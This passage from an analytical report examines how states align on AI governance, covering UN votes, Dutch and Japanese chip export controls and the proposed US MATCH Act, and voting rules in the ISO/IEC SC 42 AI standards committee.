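Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea also changed leaders between the two summits, but all four signed both declarations. A change of government matters only if the new leaders disagree with the old ones about AI, so a forecaster needs to know their policies as well as the election result. With only one clear case, nobody can say how often a new government changes a state's position.

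The fourth explanation also leaves open why the new leaders wanted something different. In September 2026 Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of protecting their lead through monopoly. These statements suggest an economic or security motive, but the United States also led under Biden, who saw the Assembly as a useful place to shape what others did. The same national interest can therefore lead two governments to opposite conclusions about the UN.

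### The Russian draft of November 2026

The United States and its European allies were on the same side again nine months after the panel vote. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the resolution, and the United States and the EU objected to it. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

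The EU had welcomed the panel in February, so it was not objecting to the panel's existence. Human rights wording probably wasn't the problem either, since the passage Kommersant quotes, that rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems, matches a phrase in the American resolution of 2024.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western governments disliked the passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies. But he was a party to the dispute, and EU governments had already accepted similar ideas in Paris and in the 2024 resolutions. The Russian draft may have gone further, for instance by dropping the condition that technology transfer be on mutually agreed terms. Or European governments may have refused to give Russia a diplomatic success during its war with Ukraine. The security explanation predicts that refusal, but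 the values explanation predicts much the same vote.

The 57 votes against the Russian text resemble the usual Western minority. In the Swiss tallies for December 2025, a resolution on a "democratic and equitable international order" passed by 119 to 55, with 7 abstentions, and several others had nearly the same split. The Russian text had about 40 fewer supporters and 40 more abstentions. If the opponents were mostly the same states, then many developing countries that normally outvote the West on such texts did not vote for this one. Their interest in cheaper technology should have led them to vote yes, so something else outweighed it, perhaps Russia's sponsorship. A published roll call would show which states opposed the text and which abstained.

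### What consensus texts and forced votes leave out

How closely China, the EU and the United States appear to align depends on which of the seven decisions in the first table are counted. If every consensus and signature counts as a yes, and the United States and the EU are both assumed to have voted against the Russian draft, China and the EU agree on 6 of 7 decisions (0.86), the United States and the EU on 5 of 7 (0.71), and the United States and China on 4 of 7 (0.57). On the two recorded votes alone, the rates are 0.50, 0.50 and 0, in the same order. The EU looks closer to China than to the United States on the first count and equally close to both on the second. Neither count reflects how much the EU and China differ on surveillance or state control.

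Consensus texts overstate agreement because negotiators remove whatever would have divided the members, while recorded votes overstate disagreement. A single state can demand a vote, so recorded votes are most common where a government wanted to protest. If the United States had not asked for a vote in February 2026, the panel would probably have been appointed by consensus, and there would be no evidence of Paraguay's opposition or Ukraine's objection to one appointment.

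Several kinds of data would give a clearer picture of states' positions. Successive drafts, with the names of the states that proposed each change, would show disagreements that don't appear in the final text. A record of who objected under the silence procedure, in which a draft passes unless a state objects before a deadline, would do the same. The dates on which governments became sponsors would separate early supporters from those that joined once the outcome was clear. Funding records would be even more informative, because a government that pays for the panel's work or for capacity-building commits money, which signing alone does not require.

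Researchers would benefit most from a divisive resolution that was reintroduced every year in nearly the same words. If the Assembly adopts the Russian resolution and Russia reintroduces it, they could see which governments change their votes after an election, a trade deal or a new security threat. No resolution on civilian AI has yet come to a recorded vote often enough to allow that.

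## Chip export controls as a test of economic against security interests

The Netherlands and Japan have both restricted exports of chipmaking tools. Both are democracies and American treaty allies, so they should follow American controls on China if values or security drive alignment. But their toolmakers earn a large share of their income in China and can lose orders worth billions because of the restrictions, which gives both governments an economic reason to refuse.

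The case therefore tests commercial interest against values and security together. It can't separate values from security, because both lead to the same prediction for these two countries. A matching control could result from shared threat, alliance dependence or coercion, so evidence about motives has to come from the details of the bargaining, especially its timing and the point at which allies stopped agreeing.

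### Why a few firms control the supply

Chip factories build circuits on silicon discs, called wafers, one thin layer at a time. A lithography machine projects the pattern for each layer onto the wafer with light, and light of a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer wavelengths. The best of these, called immersion machines, pass the light through a film of water to sharpen the image. ASML sells most immersion machines, and its main competitor is Nikon of Japan.

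New competitors would need many years to catch up. ASML and its partners spent about two decades developing EUV, and the machines depend on mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, two German firms with few rivals. Chipmakers are also reluctant to put an untried tool in a factory that costs more than $10 billion. Similar barriers protect the mostly American and Japanese makers of the tools that deposit, etch and inspect each layer.

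The United States, the Netherlands and Japan can together restrict exports of most of the world's advanced chipmaking tools, but none of them can cut off China's supply on its own. American firms make no EUV or immersion lithography machines, and if Washington stops them from selling etching tools, Japanese firms can take the orders. But many Dutch and Japanese tools contain American parts or software, which gives Washington a legal argument for controlling those tools too.

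### Why the suppliers went around Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement was the obvious forum for a common control list, but its consensus rule let Russia block any new entry. Russia had relied more on China for electronics since the Western export controls of February 2022, so it had no reason to help restrict China's chip industry.

Acting without Wassenaar raised legal problems for the allies. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, explains that the EU and Japan largely base their control lists on Wassenaar's, while a 2018 law lets the US government go well beyond them. The Dutch government used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which allows a member state to control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights if it notifies the European Commission. Japan relied on a broadly worded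 clause in its foreign trade law about maintaining international peace and security.

The three governments coordinated their controls without publishing an agreement. Each wrote and justified its own control list and issues its own licences. This avoided a Russian veto but left them with no common text to settle what each had promised. In CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee, members could check one another's licensing at regular meetings. The Dutch have kept using national measures, and Global Trade Alert's *Netherlands* records restrictions on a further set of dual-use goods in October 2024.

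### From a cancelled sale to the controls of 2023

In 2019 the Netherlands had already stopped ASML from delivering its first EUV machine to a Chinese customer, under heavy American pressure, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, the machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale itself, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. If that account is right, Washington both pressed the Dutch and tried to persuade them that China was dangerous, and nobody outside the talks can say which worked.

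On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. The controls reversed nearly 30 years of trade policy, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. The United States imposed them alone, but their long-term success depended on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. The three governments reportedly reached a deal in January 2023.

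The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced new controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March. From 1 September, companies needed a licence to export certain advanced tools, including ASML's most advanced DUV machines. She gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods from undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid unwanted long-term dependence on others, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Only the first is a security aim in the narrow sense, and the third is largely economic.

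Japan's list was broader, covering 23 types of equipment used in steps from cleaning to lithography, and took effect in July. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* reports that about ten Japanese companies would need licences and that the United States had lobbied Tokyo for months. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, denied any coordination with Washington and expected little effect on Japanese companies' earnings.

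Neither government named China as the target or mentioned a deal with the United States. The Dutch called their measure "country-neutral", and Nishimura said that Japan's measure applied to all regions. CSIS thinks this was probably meant to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. The official explanations are poor evidence of motive, because both governments had reason to hide the American role whether they acted out of conviction or under pressure.

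The first Dutch controls also cost little. ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it would need licences for its most advanced immersion machines but did not expect a material effect. The Netherlands' decision to join in 2023 is therefore weaker evidence of its willingness to make sacrifices than the diplomatic attention suggests.

### Dutch extensions in 2024 and 2025

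By 2024 the United States required ASML to get an American licence to sell two of its older immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i, to certain Chinese factories. The Netherlands then extended its own licensing to these machines from 7 September. ASML (2024) said it would therefore apply for these licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one.

The new rule tightened Dutch controls, but it also gave the Netherlands back licensing decisions that the United States had taken over. In the Dutch government's announcement, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), trade minister Reinette Klever cited security risks. The announcement also said that officials would judge applications case by case, "so this is not an export ban". The government could therefore permit sales that Washington might have refused. Without figures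 on how many licences the government granted, the 2024 extension can be read as either stricter Dutch policy or a way to protect Dutch trade from American officials.

The third Dutch measure, announced in January 2025, extended export controls to some measuring and inspection tools from that April. The government said the measure covered only a very limited number of technologies. By then the Netherlands had tightened its controls under two coalition governments. This suggests that the policy had support beyond one cabinet, but American pressure also continued throughout.

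### The MATCH Act

China could still buy and use many DUV machines under these controls. IO+ reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 now run in Chinese factories. Chinese engineers have used them to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times. This method costs more than using EUV and produces more defective chips. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

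In April 2026 two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Under the bill, US officials would list the tools that China can't make to a comparable standard and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They would then ask allied suppliers to stop selling those tools to China and to deny the listed factories other equipment. If an ally did not match the American rules by a deadline, the US government would have to apply its own controls to tools exported from that country.

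The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the version before the House committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), set different deadlines.

| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the tools and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Allies match American rules | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
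| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days |

The periods in the first two rows run from the date the bill becomes law. If that were 20 December 2026, allies would have until 19 May 2027 under the Senate bill, or until 16 October 2027 at the latest under the House text. Officials could grant the extension only if an ally was already taking verifiable steps towards equivalent rules. Under the House text, they also could not use the extension to accept weaker allied controls, and the whole law would expire after five years.

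Both versions of the bill cover foreign-made tools with any American content, whereas American rules on foreign goods often exempt products with only a small share. Washington could lift its controls on an ally's exports once that ally had equivalent rules, but would have to restore the controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules.

The Senate bill makes one concession to non-Chinese companies. Its countrywide ban exempts existing factories in China owned by firms based outside China and the other listed adversaries. This appears to spare the plants of South Korea's memory-chip makers.

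The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. Congressional leaders later agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, and he agreed on 3 December. This route makes passage likely, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). As of 5 December, the act was not yet law, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and a vote was expected in mid-December.

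Eastland also reports that negotiators softened a provision on maintenance. The earlier wording would have stopped firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the new wording would let them do so with American permission. Two big Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so a ban on new sales would barely affect them at first. Without ASML's engineers, however, their factories would turn out fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months.

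### The European objections

The Dutch government had formally rejected the act by mid-November, calling its reach over foreign firms "unacceptable". Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands wanted to make its own decisions on export controls and was working to stop the bill. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said he had passed on "serious concerns" to the American trade representative. He accepted the aim of preventing the misuse of dangerous technology, but said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed".

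On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron, speaking beside Jetten in Paris, said that Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, had said that all EU instruments remained available but that Paris would not react impulsively. Jetten planned to raise the bill with the American side at the G20 summit in Miami and announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

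These governments mostly objected to American control over decisions they regard as their own. They did not defend China, and Jetten argued that existing agreements already dealt with the risk. But the companies that stand to lose are also European. UA.News' *Premier Holandii nazwał amerykański projekt ustawy o chipach skrajnie nierozważnym*, summarizing a Politico report, says the rules could reach Zeiss and Trumpf. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) says the bill is also bad for France, which has a large chip industry. It is easier to complain to an ally about sovereignty than about lost sales, so the wording of the protests doesn't show which concern mattered more.

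American supporters of the bill also mix security and commercial arguments. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that the two countries share a security interest. But he also made a commercial argument, warning that Beijing would use the machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, drew the opposite conclusion, saying the bill would speed up China's development of rival tools.

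### EUV, DUV and ASML's sales in China

Dutch governments have accepted the ban on EUV sales to China without much public complaint but are fighting wider limits on DUV. Commercial interest easily explains the difference. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so it loses no existing sales if the ban stays, whereas DUV machines and their maintenance provide most of its income from China.

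China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's net sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion, according to the company's annual report as quoted by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. IO+ gives 33 percent, which may be China's share of machine sales alone. ASML expected China's share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026, before any new American law. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, a 20 percent share would still be about €6.5 billion.

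Dassen estimated that a full ban on servicing in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. On 2025 figures, the revenue loss would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion. ASML's service income from China is usually estimated at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen's figure probably includes machines that customers would no longer buy if nobody could maintain them. ASML also had reason to stress the damage while Congress was deciding. Even so, the expected loss was much larger than in 2023, when ASML expected no material effect and the Dutch government imposed the controls. By 2026 the government was lobbying against the act.

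Security concerns can also explain why the Dutch government restricted EUV machines more tightly than older ones. EUV machines matter most for making the best chips cheaply and in large numbers, so a government worried about China's armed forces would ban them first and treat older machines more leniently. The Dutch government also required export licences for the most advanced DUV machines in 2023 and for two older models in 2024. Chinese factories wanted all of these machines, so a government interested only in sales would not have restricted them. But the Dutch government never announced a general refusal to license them, and Chinese customers kept buying DUV machines on a large scale.

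Between 2023 and 2026 the controls became more expensive, and over the same period Washington went from negotiating them to threatening to impose them. The best case for separating the effects of these changes is the two American licensing requirements that the Netherlands took over in 2024, because Washington had imposed them but they affected only two models. The Dutch responded by adopting a rule of their own, and there was nothing like the campaign against the MATCH Act. This suggests that cost matters a good deal, although one episode is thin evidence, and taking back the licences also satisfied the Dutch wish to decide for themselves.

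### Chinese counter-pressure

Beijing has tried to deter governments and companies from joining the American controls. In March 2023 its ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, said that the new controls would "not be without consequences". In May the Chinese commerce ministry urged Japan to drop its measures at once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023). Foreign minister Qin Gang reminded his visiting Japanese counterpart that the United States had once held back Japan's chip industry, and said that Japan should not "help a villain do evil".

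Both governments went ahead with the controls despite these threats, though the threats probably influenced the neutral wording. China's supply of raw materials gives it more leverage. According to CSIS, in 2021 China refined 85 percent of the world's rare earths, which many electronic products need. Even Washington has made concessions under this kind of pressure. In November 2025, it suspended for a year a rule extending its export controls to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, as part of a truce that also eased Chinese limits on rare earths.

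The Netherlands has itself faced Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 it took special powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared the owner would move technology and production away. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries warned they would run out of parts. The Dutch suspended their order in November, after China began allowing shipments. Although the dispute was over control of a company rather than sales to China, it showed Dutch ministers how quickly Beijing could hurt European industry.

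Companies may now face penalties from both the United States and China. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might therefore break Chinese rules if it obeyed an American ban on servicing. This adds to the economic case against the MATCH Act and may also give European governments a reason to leave the controls to Washington, so that China has less cause to blame them. The joint consultations on export controls that Berendsen and the Chinese foreign minister reaffirmed in Beijing may have been meant partly to limit this risk.

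### Pax Silica and the November 2026 rule

The United States has also built a looser and wider coalition. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from critical minerals to chips and data centres. Participants include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. India joined in February 2026.

Security ties explain more of the group's membership than shared political values, which can't explain why it includes Gulf monarchies. The UAE and Qatar depend on American protection, and India fears China. Commercial interests also fit, because the Gulf states want American chips and have energy and money to offer, while India wants investment in its electronics industry. Membership commits states to little, though, because the group's declaration is not binding and does not require members to copy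 American export controls.

Membership has not protected countries from American controls either. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to advanced chips, in response to Chinese firms renting computing power from data centres abroad, most visibly in Southeast Asia. American rules had allowed this. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that such access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

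Under the rule, anyone who sends advanced American chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a licence if they know the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. That amount equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Data centres that were already providing such access must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, according to the National Law Review (2026).

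The other part now requires a licence to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the American law firm Holland & Knight, adds that the UAE faces the same requirement, with an exception for approved companies. It also says that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for the rule's "authorized" status, so factories need a licence to ship certain chips made to their designs unless Washington has already approved the designer.

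Singapore, the UAE and Israel face restrictions even though they take part in Pax Silica, so Washington evidently treats it more as a source of investment and supplies than as a group of trusted partners. Brazil and Israel are also democracies, so the restrictions on them are evidence against the values explanation. The list of destinations reflects where the United States thinks smugglers might divert chips to China. Officials will also consider how well each country enforces export controls and works with American investigators. A government that wants its firms to get chips easily therefore has a reason to adopt controls closer to the American ones, even if it does not fear China.

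### Shared threat, coercion and commerce

Some evidence suggests that states align on export controls because they see a shared threat. The Netherlands has repeatedly tightened its controls and has kept them while opposing the MATCH Act, and European officials say they share the American aim. Japan, which has a territorial dispute with China and lies within range of its missiles, adopted a broader control list than the Netherlands, as this explanation predicts. But Japan also makes a wider range of chipmaking tools, so the length of its list partly reflects its industry.

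*Silicon Statecraft Alignment* (Lin and Liu 2025) reports that Taiwan faces the greatest threat from China and that its export controls have moved closer to American policy. But Taiwan also depends on American arms, so its case can't show whether the shift comes from fear of China or dependence on the United States. South Korea is a more useful test because it depends on American protection but fears North Korea more than China. If dependence alone produced alignment on chips, South Korea should have been one of the most willing partners, yet Tran argues that it hedges because a firm commitment to either the United States or China could bring retaliation from the other.

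Coercion explains the timing better. The cancellation of the EUV sale followed American pressure, the 2023 controls followed American controls, and the 2024 extension followed an American rule covering the same machines. The MATCH Act makes the threat explicit. But if pressure alone had produced agreement in 2023, Congress would have had less need for the act three years later. The European campaign against the act shows that allies resist when the demand is large, as several did over the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982.

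The United States has weakened the argument that allies should sacrifice sales for security. It has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China and, according to IO+, took a quarter of the proceeds in exchange. Another measure attached to the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. If Congress passes it, Americans would bear more of the cost, which by the logic of Mastanduno's history of CoCom should make allied cooperation easier.

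Commercial interest alone can't explain why the Netherlands and Japan adopted any controls, since staying out would have let their toolmakers take orders that American firms had to turn down. But it explains well how far they went. They accepted measures when their companies expected small losses, and the Dutch fought one that threatened large losses. Most plausibly, a mixture of security fears and American pressure brought both countries into the coalition, while concern for their companies' sales limited what they would do as members.

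Statistical studies can't easily measure that mixture, because so few countries make the tools. *GPS-Bench* (2026) instead ran a simulation in which 13 AI agents represented governments, firms and other groups affected by the American controls of 2022. Each agent had a documented record and a set of motives. The agents representing Chinese chipmakers and AI labs, the foreign toolmakers, the EU and India all came to favor adjusting the controls. The two representing China's government and Taiwan favored keeping them because they benefited. In the simulation, China's government used the controls to justify self-reliance, and Taiwan's factories stayed indispensable.

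When the agents could make deals, however, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both the American and Chinese sides. The agents agreed with rivals about policy on economic grounds but still chose partners according to the US–China rivalry. This resembles the Dutch position, but it is not evidence about real governments, because the designers supplied the agents' motives and the language models behind them were probably trained on accounts of what happened after 2022.

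### Evidence that could decide between them

Under the inequality used earlier for export controls, a government joins if t + p × g + s exceeds c + r. Here t is its gain in safety, p × g is the protection it might lose by refusing, s is any threatened penalty, c is lost sales and r is Chinese retaliation. Suppose the first three terms add up to 4 and, in 2023, c and r are both 1, so the government joins. If a wider control raises c to 5 and r to 2 while the other terms stay the same, it refuses.

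Suppose an American law will stop the sales anyway. The firms lose 5 whether or not their government joins, so c drops out of the comparison, leaving only r = 2. The government joins again, although it fears China no more than before. If the MATCH Act becomes law and the Netherlands then adopts matching controls, its decision will therefore reveal very little about its view of China. It might simply want to issue the licences itself, as it did in 2024. If r is greater than 4, it may prefer to do nothing and let Washington take the blame.

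Dutch and Japanese licensing decisions would be better evidence of motive than new rules. If officials refuse most applications for machines that Washington does not require them to refuse, they probably see a danger themselves. If they approve nearly all of them, the controls were probably a concession to Washington. Figures for each type of machine would also show whether officials refuse more often when a machine has greater military value, or less often when it is worth more to ASML.

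Relaxing the American controls would be an even clearer test. The United States has already traded away one export rule in talks with China, and the House version of the MATCH Act would expire after five years. If Washington eased its controls, a government that had joined out of fear would keep its own, while one that had joined under pressure would soon start to loosen them, even though sales to China would be worth the same to ASML in both cases.

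## Small groups in technical standards committees

Ministers decide on export controls, but engineers, lawyers and consultants write most technical standards. Much of the work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, which is ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. JTC 1 set up SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, and SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018.

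National bodies can join SC 42 as participating members, which must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings, or as observers, which can comment but not vote on most of its work. According to ISO, SC 42 had 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2024) lists 37 participating members and 23 observers for October 2023, with about 250 delegates and experts. A meeting that large can't write a standard, so smaller groups do the drafting and a few office-holders steer each text towards a vote.

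### Who writes the draft

The ISO/IEC (2026) Directives set out the procedure. ISO (2026) announced that this edition would replace several overlapping rulebooks, including one for information technology, from 5 October 2026.

A new standard usually begins as a proposal from a national body. The proposer nominates a project leader and must supply at least an outline, preferably a first draft. This gives the proposer an advantage, because everyone else then has to amend its text.

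Members normally have 12 weeks to vote on the proposal. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must be in favour, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of those supporters must also promise experts for the project. A proposal with 30 votes for and 2 against fails if only four supporters offer an expert, even after a second call for volunteers, while one with 14 votes for and 7 against passes if five do. A few countries willing to pay for experts can therefore achieve more than a larger number that support the proposal without offering any.

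A working group then writes the text. National bodies and approved outside organisations appoint its members, who take part as individual experts and not as spokespeople for their countries. ISO and IEC do not pay them, so experts usually need an employer, a client or a grant to pay for their time. SC 42 appoints a convenor to run each group for up to three years and can reappoint them without limit. The convenor runs the discussion and reports the result to SC 42, but can't simply overrule the experts because the group works by consensus.

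The penholder is the project editor, who updates the draft and must follow the group's instructions. If a project has no editor, its leader does this. Editors still have some freedom because a group may agree on what a clause should achieve before it agrees on the wording. One person can also hold several posts. In October 2024, the British expert Adam Leon Smith was convenor of the group on testing AI systems and editor of two other projects.

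ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached its final vote within 36 months, though one extension of up to 12 months is possible. A few determined experts who can't win a vote may therefore still stop a text by prolonging the discussion.

### Who decides that members agree

When the working group has finished, all SC 42 members have at least eight weeks to comment on the draft. The secretariat, which ANSI runs, collects the comments and, after consulting the chair and the project leader, recommends a meeting, a revised draft or a move to the formal ballot. If two participating members object to skipping the meeting, SC 42 must hold one.

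The chair then judges whether the members have reached consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide which interests are important in each case. Sustained opposition is not a veto, though those who maintain it can appeal. If the chair is unsure, a two-thirds vote may be enough to let the text proceed. The chair can therefore have more influence at this stage than a voting national body, despite having no vote.

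ANSI also nominates the chair, whom JTC 1 must approve by a two-thirds majority. Wael Diab, whom SC 42's records list under the United States, has been chair since 2017. ISO lists his term as running until the end of 2027, although the new Directives limit a chair to nine years in total. SC 42 will therefore need a new chair soon.

ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) lists Diab, the chair, as vice president for AI standardization and strategy at Futurewei, a US research company owned by Huawei. He would count on the American side by country but on the Chinese side by employer. The Directives require the chair and the secretariat to set national positions aside, and neither way of counting shows how Diab has used the post.

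### How eight countries can stop a text that twenty support

The draft next goes to a 12-week vote of all national bodies, including those that have not joined SC 42. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. If the draft passes but needs technical changes, it normally goes to a final six-week vote with the same thresholds.

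If 28 participating members vote, 20 for and 8 against, the text fails. Support is 71 percent, above the required two-thirds, but opposition is 29 percent, above the permitted quarter. With 21 for and 7 against it would pass, because 7 is exactly a quarter of 28. Eight votes against are therefore enough to block the text, but the result can change if others vote or abstain.

| | For | Against | Support among participating members | Opposition among all voters | Result |
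|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 participating members vote | 20 | 8 | 71.4% | 28.6% | Fails |
| One opponent abstains | 20 | 7 | 74.1% | 25.9% | Fails |
| Two opponents abstain | 20 | 6 | 76.9% | 23.1% | Passes |
| Four outside countries also vote yes | 24 | 8 | 71.4% | 25.0% | Passes |
| Ten members oppose, 12 outside countries vote yes | 30 | 10 | 64.3% | 25.0% | Fails |

The fourth row shows how supporters can win approval for a text that would otherwise fail by persuading countries that took no part in writing it. As the last row shows, this doesn't work if more than a third of the participating members that vote are against the text, however many other countries vote for it.

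Opponents also must express political objections in technical terms, or their votes will not count. If the comments with a negative vote do not look clearly technical, the secretariat contacts the country that cast it, and any disagreement goes to the technical management board, which supervises the committees.

These rules favour groups of small countries over single large ones. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists 25 participating members for its May 2026 meeting, ten of them EU states. If those 25 voted on a text, seven could block it. The EU states could do that alone if their national bodies agreed, while the United States or China would need six partners. But the EU does not direct how national bodies vote, and the member states' industries compete on many subjects.

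### What the public can see of the votes

ISO and IEC share the ballot results with national bodies but not with the public. One report from another JTC 1 subcommittee is available online, however. ISO/IEC's *Report of voting* (2025), on a proposal about weaknesses in the programming language Fortran, lists each country's answers on whether to start the work and whether to take part. With a set of such reports for SC 42, researchers could easily calculate agreement rates between countries, as they do for UN votes.

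SC 42's working documents also require a user account. The closest public substitute for its ballots is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), which names the countries that objected or abstained when members decided on new projects, appointments and deadlines. It covers only one week, at a meeting in Versailles, and does not include votes on the text of standards.

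Of the 34 resolutions, 21 passed unanimously, nine drew objections and four drew only abstentions. The table lists those objections alongside the posts that each country's experts held or stood to gain. Countries are those of the national bodies, which may differ from an expert's nationality or their employer's country.

| | Convenors (12) | Editor posts renewed (27) | Editors nominated for proposed projects (6) | Objections (16) |
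|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU members | 5 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Britain | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Japan | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| South Korea | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| India | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Australia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

At Versailles, members requested ballots on six new projects, all with nominated editors from Asian national bodies. Five of the requests drew objections, all from Britain, the United States, Germany or Australia. The dispute extended beyond Washington and Beijing, as the United States objected to all three Indian projects as well as the Chinese one. Britain also objected to the Chinese project and two of the Indian ones, while South Korea abstained on the Chinese one.

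Shared values and alliances don't explain that pattern well, since India is a democracy that the United States wants as a partner against China. The resolutions don't record the reasons for the objections. Countries with established posts may have been resisting newer participants that wanted their own projects. The objectors may also have thought that the proposals were weak or repetitive, or that SC 42 already had too many projects.

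Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia objected to India's proposal for a standard on the quality of generative AI output, and four other countries abstained. The proposal evidently had enough support elsewhere, because SC 42 was developing the standard a year later, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce.

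### Chinese, American and European participation

Claims about who dominates AI standards often mix up attendance, proposals, committee posts and adopted text. Attendance shows who can pay for travel and time, proposals show who wants to set the agenda, and posts show whom the other members trust or who volunteered. Adopted text is the best evidence of influence, but measuring influence this way would require comparing successive drafts with each participant's comments, and those are confidential.

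At Versailles, European countries did best, with five of the 12 convenors and seven of the 27 renewed editor posts. The United States had few of either, but it held the chair and the secretariat, and ANSI also manages JTC 1. China had one convenor and two renewed editor posts, while Germany, Britain and Japan each had four renewed editor posts. The 27 editor posts include only those SC 42 renewed that week, so other editors are not counted.

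China's participation has grown from a low base, and some observers attribute the growth to a state strategy. In 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a national outline on standards that called for a more active Chinese role in international bodies. The Chinese government also directs its national standards body, so it can ask competing firms to support one another's proposals.

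Others see ordinary catch-up by a very large industry. Chinese companies sell AI systems in many countries and employ many of the engineers who understand them, so they now do what American, German and Japanese companies have done for decades. The 2021 outline also fits this account, because its target of converting at least 85 percent of international standards into Chinese ones makes sense for an economy that wants its products to work abroad.

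The Versailles figures don't support the idea that China controls SC 42. They are compatible with a state campaign that is at an early stage or has failed, and with Chinese companies caring more about other forums. China's share of activity was much larger in the ITU study group that discussed New IP, the Huawei plan that ten African governments supported. A state strategy should work better there because governments hold the votes, but telecommunications is also one of China's strongest industries, which could explain the larger share.

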